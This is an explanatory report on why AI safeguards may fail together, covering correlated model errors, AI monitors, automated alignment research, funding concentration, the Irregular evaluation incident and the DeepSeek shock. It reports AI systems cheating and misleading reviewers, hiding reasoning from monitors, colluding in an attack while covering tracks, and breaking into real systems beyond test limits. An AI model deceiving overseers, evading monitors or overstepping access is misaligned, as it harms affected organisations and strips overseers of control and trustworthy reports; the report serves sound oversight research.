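### Where do plans rely on AI?

In the table, "planned" means that a published plan or proposal gives the job to AI. "Inferred" means that people would probably need AI's help because there would be too much material to read.

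| Job | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Designs and tests ways of training models to behave well | In use on a small scale; planned for most of the work in Plan A |
| Monitoring other AI | Reads what a model does and writes, and flags anything suspicious | In use at OpenAI; planned for Plan A's guarded data centers |
| Finding security flaws | Searches for weaknesses in software, including the software that protects model weights | In use |
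| Checking an agreement | Looks for signs of cheating in research logs and inspection records | Inferred |
| Writing and reviewing safety cases | Assembles the evidence that a model is safe enough to use, or looks for gaps in it | In use for some of the evidence; planned for the whole case |
| Advising officials | Summarizes reports and compares options | Inferred |

Suppose one model does several of these jobs, and its training has made it too confident that a certain test detects dangerous behavior. As a researcher, it recommends a training method because models trained that way pass the test. As a reviewer, it accepts the test results, and as an adviser, it tells a minister that the risk is low. The same mistake has then got past three safeguards, and the minister may take their agreement as confirmation.

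### Why would several AIs make the same mistake?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of one model forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions and traded on their forecasts. The market was right 68 percent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone, which was right 70 percent of the time. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.68. A standard formula converts a group of n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

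Equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would still be equivalent to less than 1.5. Shared weights probably explain only part of the correlation, because some of it comes from hard questions that unrelated forecasters would also get wrong.

The same problem could make a dangerous model look safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a program in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe, and each generation that passes helps judge its successor. Even assuming that none of the AIs is trying to deceive anyone, the researchers think the program could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because the evidence would come from AIs with the same weights, training data and reward signals.

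In a hypothetical example, a developer starts with even odds that a new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. It then receives ten papers, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds drop to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, they may be worth little more than one paper, which would leave a chance of about 33 percent. The assessment could be wrong even if every paper is sound, because the developer could have counted the same assumption ten times.

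Human reviewers are a less independent check than they seem. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test.

Physicists once believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments eventually showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't safely rely on experiments to correct their mistakes, because they might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous AI.

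### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Plan A would have AIs from several companies and countries monitor one another. This should help, but experiments suggest it would help less than one would expect from the number of companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong answers. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

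Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, accuracy added about 5 points and a shared company about 7. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, so a government that chose those two models for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

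Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each get 90 percent of four-choice questions right would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The actual calculation also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

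Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model above a Llama model that did better on the multiple-choice version. They found that a grader gives weaker models credit for mistakes it shares, and marks stronger models down for correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. A developer that used an older, trusted model to check a newer one could therefore miss some real errors and receive false alarms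 about good work.

Models from different companies also appear to make similar mistakes when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Possible causes include overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. The correlations need careful interpretation, because some of the models may have seen the answers in training. Even perfect forecasters would also have correlated errors, since an event with a 10 percent chance would surprise all of them when it happened.

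Multiple-choice tests have weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will all make the same apparent mistake. Writing software is closer to the work safeguards need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two preprints this year repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, and found that the programs often failed together.

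*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also identifies a gap in the engineering standard for independent checking, which requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organizations could meet all three conditions even if both license the same model. Inspectors from rival countries could have the same problem if, as Anthropic alleges, Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones. The inspectors would want to catch each other cheating, but their AIs might miss the same things.

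### Which alignment methods fail under the same conditions?

Whether anyone can trust these AIs depends largely on how developers train them. Dung and Mai compared seven methods:

- Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgments to train a stronger model.
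- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AIs, and then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

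They then asked whether each method would be vulnerable under seven conditions. The table gives their answers.

| Method | Developers won't pay the cost | Capability jump | Early deception | AIs collude | Misbehavior spreads | Checking is as hard as doing | Good behavior doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
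| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Early deception means that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. Collusion means that AIs cooperate when they should be checking one another. It is no longer purely hypothetical, since hundreds of OpenAI agents joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Misbehavior spreads when training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. The last column covers models that behave well in training but not in new situations.

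Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five weaknesses, and the rows for the last two methods are identical. All three are cheap and easy to add to companies' existing training, so a developer could use all three and get much less protection than the number of methods suggests. The weakness in the last column is the most common and affects every method except Scientist AI.

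Dung and Mai's preferred combination of practical methods is debate with representation engineering. The two share only the last weakness, since representation engineering covers debate's other problems and debate covers early deception. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained through debate, so researchers still need to test whether the two work together. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no definite weakness in the table, but Scientist AI would need a different kind of training and would probably be less capable for some time, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might build it, since they are under less competitive pressure.

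Dung and Mai based the table on judgment rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" doesn't indicate how likely the condition is or how badly the method would fail. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table lists it as prone to neither. If the text is correct, that method has four weaknesses instead of two. The untested methods may also look better partly because nobody has seen how they fail in practice.

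### What have automated alignment researchers achieved?

AI can already do some alignment research well. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on work from an Anthropic fellowship program in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, in small open models. For each behavior, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on public benchmarks and reading one another's results.

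The best methods improved all ten behaviors, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the AI doing the research never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the behaviors, and the AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the AI closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

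The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which also gave it more chances to get a lucky score. The AI has a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

On flattery, 98 percent of the copies' methods used one basic approach, and on power-seeking 95 percent did. If the shared approach had a flaw that the benchmarks didn't detect, nearly all the alternatives would have it too. Two extra runs rejected any idea that wasn't new enough, and their winning methods were more original than the human ones. In open-ended audits, the more original method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. Developers can therefore get more variety from the same model by asking for it, but the results won't always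 be better.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. However, the reviewer that approved the code and the model that confirmed the cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model ran and scored the open-ended audits. Claude may have missed some tricks that another copy of Claude would think of. The withheld benchmark is a better safeguard here because the operating system prevented the AI researchers from accessing the benchmark's data.

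In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is a small example of the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which one AI helps align a more capable one.

The results apply to problems that researchers already know how to measure. The paper's second version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It is harder to notice a problem that nobody has a test for. After Claude models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviors, but still finds it hard to identify the most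 worrying behaviors in advance.

### Is AI's reasoning getting harder to read?

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, the notes it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it could evade OpenAI's monitors.

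OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitors catch less. OpenAI treats training as its main protection against misalignment and monitoring as an additional layer. Losing readable reasoning would weaken monitoring and remove some of the evidence that training is working.

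The problem could also spread to other companies. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a model several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow any of the reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, monitors at several companies could become less effective for the same reason, even if each company had built its own monitors.

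### Could plans do without AI's help?

Refusing AI's help would also be risky. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment research can keep up when AI models are already helping to build their successors. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research while people do all the safety work by hand, safety will probably fall behind. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. A plan that avoided AI would therefore depend less on trustworthy AI and more on having enough time, which sudden progress could take away. Developers would also be most tempted during sudden progress to hand work to AI they had not properly checked.

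The danger depends partly on whether people can check the AI's results. If an AI finds a security flaw, engineers can confirm it by showing that an attack works. They have no such test for the flaws it missed, so it makes sense to have several different models search. An AI's judgment about whether ten experiments show that a new model is safe is much harder to check, and Bowkis and colleagues think current training methods don't make AI reliable at such judgments.

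Using a variety of models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate this variety, and recommends measuring how the models behave. One way would be to extend a test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI's help. If two models kept missing the same errors, using both would add little.

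Sometimes the most accurate models are the better choice even if they are similar. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, employers did best when they used the latest models from different companies, although randomly chosen models were less alike. For safety reviews, the choice depends on how the reviewers' opinions are combined. A weak but unusual model may make the panel worse if the majority decides. If a single objection prompts a person to investigate, that model could catch something the others missed, but it would also raise more false alarms.

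Those investigations need people with enough time to do them, but reviewers may be under pressure to approve research quickly because AI can produce far more of it than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that convey as much of it as possible. People could check these experiments carefully, though they would also need to check that the AI hadn't left out inconvenient results.

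## Do labs, funders and governments share the same assumptions?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and the organizations that build, fund and regulate them can too. Labs, funders and governments share several assumptions about how AI will develop, and they rely on many of the same donors, experts and outside testers. If a shared assumption is false, or if one of these donors, experts or testers makes a mistake, several safeguards can fail at once even though different people run them.

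In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop that every farmer grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when many decision-makers share an algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate and no shock occurs.

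In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. In an example with invented numbers, one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first half the time and otherwise ranks her too low to be hired. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent.

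P(a firm hires her, if both use recruiters) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

P(a firm hires her, if both use the algorithm) = 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the candidate 36 percent of the time with the algorithm and 35 percent with its own recruiter. If the rival uses a recruiter, the firm's chance is at least 45 percent with the algorithm and 37.5 percent with its own recruiter. So both firms adopt the algorithm, and each has a 36 percent chance of hiring her, instead of the 37.5 percent it would have if both used recruiters.

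The proof requires two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it judges applicants less accurately. And when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than the second choice. The loss can also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on it in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. For transition plans, the greater danger is still a shock that hits everyone who made the same choice.

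### Which assumptions are most widely shared?

Four assumptions are common in plans and policies: present alignment methods will keep working, AI will help solve alignment, the race with China limits what is possible, and a warning will come before a disaster. Boaz Barak accepts a version of all four in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He works at OpenAI and Harvard but was giving his own opinions.

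Barak thinks developers can reduce misalignment as models improve, mainly through investment and good execution rather than new discoveries. Anthropic's alignment plan relies on a similar bet about early AGI. Mowshowitz sees no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Anthropic's bet is about systems much weaker than superintelligence, so these views are less opposed than they seem. But Barak admits that misalignment could grow from one generation of AI to the next, in which case success with early AGI would offer little reassurance about later systems.

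The case for AI's help depends on how current models fail. Barak argues that they misread a task or cheat at it, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a monitor won't conspire with the model it watches, and developers can even use a monitor stronger than that model. Plan A also relies on AI researchers, though under guard. Even if Barak is right, Bowkis and colleagues' doubts about AI's judgment remain, because they apply to honest models too. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 OpenAI agents were trying to complete their assigned task, which fits Barak's description, but they acted together and often tried to cover their tracks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

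The assumption about China has the most support in government. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Trump rejected limits on AI in September because he was more worried about losing the lead. He has since announced joint guardrails with Xi, so his view may be changing. Barak and Anthropic also want the United States and its allies to stay ahead. In a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of rival AI companies agreed that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. MIRI and Plan A go further and propose actual agreements.

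Barak expects to see warning signs if AI is heading toward a takeover, and he wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming before a model becomes good at it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scenario in which an AI manipulates its own training and escapes before anyone understands the danger. Kokotajlo shares their worry about hidden goals.

| If this assumption is false | What happens to the safeguards |
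|---|---|
| Present methods will keep working | Alignment training fails, and good test results give false comfort |
| AI will help solve alignment | AI research, AI monitors and AI reviews of safety evidence all become unreliable |
| The race with China limits what is possible | Governments will have passed up long pauses and a verified agreement for no good reason |
| There will be a warning | Company thresholds, emergency laws and public pressure come too late |

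One discovery could undermine three of these assumptions. If training produced a capable model that hid its real goals, the training would have failed, the model would be dangerous to use as a researcher or monitor, and its good behavior would hide the warning signs. The assumption about China is different because believing it helps make it true. If each government expects the other to race, neither will try hard to find out whether a deal is possible.

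### How concentrated are money, people and policies?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists rough estimates for 11 funders that total about $550 million in 2025, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving, or over 70 percent. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion of about $1.8 billion, or 56 percent. The totals leave out what companies and governments spend themselves, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The list also has fewer independent donors than funders, because Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money with his wife, Cari Tuna, is helping to start another fund on it.

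Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the best test of funding concentration is whether another funder could replace the main one if it withdrew. He thinks many grantees have no such replacement. He has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. That could discourage researchers from testing an assumption their main donor holds, even if the donor would be glad to fund the test. Lewars advises donors and runs his own fund, a conflict of interest he acknowledges.

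Adding funders would also make it more likely that someone funds a harmful project. As an invented example, suppose each funder independently backs a good but unusual project half the time and a harmful one 5 percent of the time. With four funders instead of one, the chance that at least one backs the project rises from 50 to 94 percent for the good project and from 5 to 19 percent for the harmful one. Lewars therefore prefers a handful of large, professional funders who share information. He also concedes that new foundations wouldn't add much variety if they hired people with the same views.

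The same experts move between the labs, the evaluators and government. Of the 20 signatories that *Pacing the Frontier* displays first, eight once worked at OpenAI and now work for other developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those 20 are well-known people, so they aren't a representative sample. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the center that METR grew out of, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Coefficient Giving partly grew, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy.

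Experts who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and sometimes their disagreements. Amodei and others, for example, left OpenAI partly over its direction. But a government that hires only from labs may hear the labs' assumptions repeated as independent advice. Companies can also restrict contact between their staff and outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

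Company policies also resemble one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger protections when a model crosses one. If the tests miss the crossing, all three policies fail. One careless competitor could also weaken both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's promise to pause depends on its lead over rivals, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

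Several companies also use the same outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's choices in November, when METR was already investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents. The four will at least look for different problems, since Apollo studies whether models could secretly work against their developers while Goodfire examines models during training. But a thief who broke into a shared evaluator might gain access to several companies' models. METR (2026) reported that attackers who may have wanted such access targeted it in May. Demand for these few groups could grow quickly, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

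### What happened at Irregular?

In 2026, one testing firm's mistake led models from four leading AI companies to break into real computer systems. The firm, Irregular, is based in Tel Aviv and had about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and it measured new models' hacking ability before their release. In a typical exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information.

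The developers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular had left the internet connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Because of the false instruction, models that reached real systems took them for part of the exercise.

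Irregular had named one fictional target without realizing a real website used the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real organization and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. In a third, an unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

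| Company | Made public | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into the systems of three organizations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website with the fictional target's name |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems, once by guessing a password |

The mistake came to light after an unrelated incident, the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026) and had told Google by the end of the month. But when a reporter asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected, Irregular wouldn't say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI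 hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google then argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped on realizing its mistake (ANI, *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*).

People disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traced the problem to one test scenario and called the disclosures "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had described three incidents, each in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents one, and that outsiders could not check anything in the report, which gave no dates or total (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’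 in AI hacking postmortem*). In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure but had still disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

People also disagree about whether to blame the supplier or the models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that what looked like four labs losing control of their models was largely one supplier's mistake. The publication Effort put all the responsibility on Anthropic and Irregular, according to AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*. It noted that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. Anthropic at first said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth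 incident that its first review had missed, it said that Claude had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that it was on the real internet.

Both explanations seem partly right. The open connection was a common cause, and none of these break-ins would have happened without it. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized that the system was real, while Google says its model stopped. Irregular's mistake also can't explain every incident of the summer. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that the firm had no part in the Hugging Face attack or in one involving the Chinese model Kimi.

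The case also weakens the assumption that there will be a warning, because the evidence was in the logs for weeks or months before anyone noticed it. Irregular says that break-ins happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot among the attacks the models were supposed to make. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had properly checked the connection because both believed it was closed, so they did not provide independent layers of protection.

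### Why use common standards at all?

Common standards and suppliers have advantages. If every company uses the same test, a regulator can compare their models. A minimum standard also protects the public from companies that would otherwise do less. Sharing a supplier helps companies learn faster. Once Anthropic had found the open connection, Irregular could warn its other clients within days and fix the problem for all of them. Four testing firms might each have made a different mistake, and some of those mistakes might still be undiscovered.

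Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies use the same excellent testing firm, which has a 1 percent chance of leaving a connection open. Or suppose each company hires a different, weaker firm with a 2 percent chance of doing so.

| Arrangement | At least one company has an open connection | All four do |
|---|---|---|
| One shared firm | 1% | 1% |
| Four separate firms | 7.8% | 0.000016% |

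The shared firm is safer if one failure is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be with a superintelligent AI trying to escape, but the separate firms are safer if disaster happens only when everyone fails. For example, if four teams look for a flaw in a safety argument, it is better if they use different methods, because only one team has to find it.

The companies now want shared rules for tests like Irregular's. OpenAI promised to bring together other labs, independent evaluators and national AI institutes, and Irregular plans to publish a paper on best practice. In October the UK's AI Security Institute issued technical guidance on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The rules will have to specify whether a test may ever allow internet access. Lahav and the institute argue that controlled access can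 make a test more realistic, since real attackers use the internet. But in the institute's own tests in July, where it deliberately allowed access, models from OpenAI and another lab took 19 actions outside the permitted limits. If a common rule permits access and the controls prove too weak, every lab that follows the rule will have the same problem.

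## What did the DeepSeek shock of January 2025 do to existing safeguards?

In January 2025 a Chinese startup, DeepSeek, released an AI model that matched one of the best American models on several tests, and many people concluded that the American lead was nearly gone. The episode is a rare real-world test of whether one event can weaken several AI safeguards at once. It damaged confidence in the lead and made at least one American company hurry, but export controls stayed in place. Governments also lost interest in safety rules at about the same time, though mostly for other reasons.

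### What could R1 do, and what did it cost?

The model, R1, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of the first well-known such model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and let anyone download the weights, build products on them and use the model's answers to train other models.

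*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December. The company rewarded an early version of R1 for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, without showing it examples of human reasoning. During training, that version's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The table compares the finished R1 with o1, using OpenAI's own figures for o1 because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from China.

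| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

"On par" was therefore fair for mathematics but generous for factual knowledge.

The cost that people quoted, about $5.6 million, was for V3 rather than R1. It came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplied the chip time for the final training run by an assumed rent:

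2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its training cost estimate leaves out earlier research and test runs. The estimate also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would probably have cost tens of millions of dollars. Guo and colleagues later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000. Both numbers are useful for comparing training runs, but many people compared them with American companies' entire budgets.

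On 27 January, a week after the release, investors sold technology shares. Nvidia fell by just under 17 percent and lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. It recovered part of the loss the next day. V3's cost had been public for a month, so the sudden fall suggests that many investors shared the assumption that leading AI would always need enormous numbers of Nvidia's best chips, and began to doubt it at the same time.

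### Which safeguards changed by the end of the Paris summit?

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The table shows five safeguards as they stood just before R1's release and at the end of the summit.

| Safeguard | Before R1 | After the summit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the US lead | Some estimates of two or three years | OpenAI expects a smaller lead | Weakened |
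| Export controls | Ban on selling the best AI chips to China | Same ban | Held |
| Caution over releases | Promises to publish safety frameworks | Several frameworks published, but OpenAI hurries | Slightly weakened |
| Protection against copying of outputs | Contract terms and hidden reasoning | Accusations of copying, and less hidden reasoning | Weakened, strengthened later |
| Government interest in safety rules | US reporting duty and two safety summits | No reporting duty, and no US or UK signature in Paris | Weakened |

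In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, estimated the American lead at two or three years. On 27 January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Four days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many claims about the threat were greatly overstated, and estimated that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but if he was right, the lead was shorter than Schmidt thought even before R1, and part of the apparent loss was a correction of an earlier overestimate.

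The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules and Washington did not ban until October 2023. R1 was therefore better evidence of a gap in the early rules than of a failure to enforce them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. But Amodei argued that controls had become even more important. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, supported stricter controls at his Senate hearing on 29 January, saying of DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips that "it's got to end".

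Altman announced on 27 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company released a reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but this is weak evidence of haste because Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks. The research agent that OpenAI launched on 2 February is slightly better evidence, because the company didn't publish the agent's safety report until 25 February. Yoshua Bengio, who led an international report on AI safety for the Paris summit, warned that a closer race is usually bad for safety.

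Public promises held up better. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the summit in France. Meta published its framework on 3 February. The next day, Google DeepMind published a stronger version of its own framework, but Google also dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition for AI leadership.

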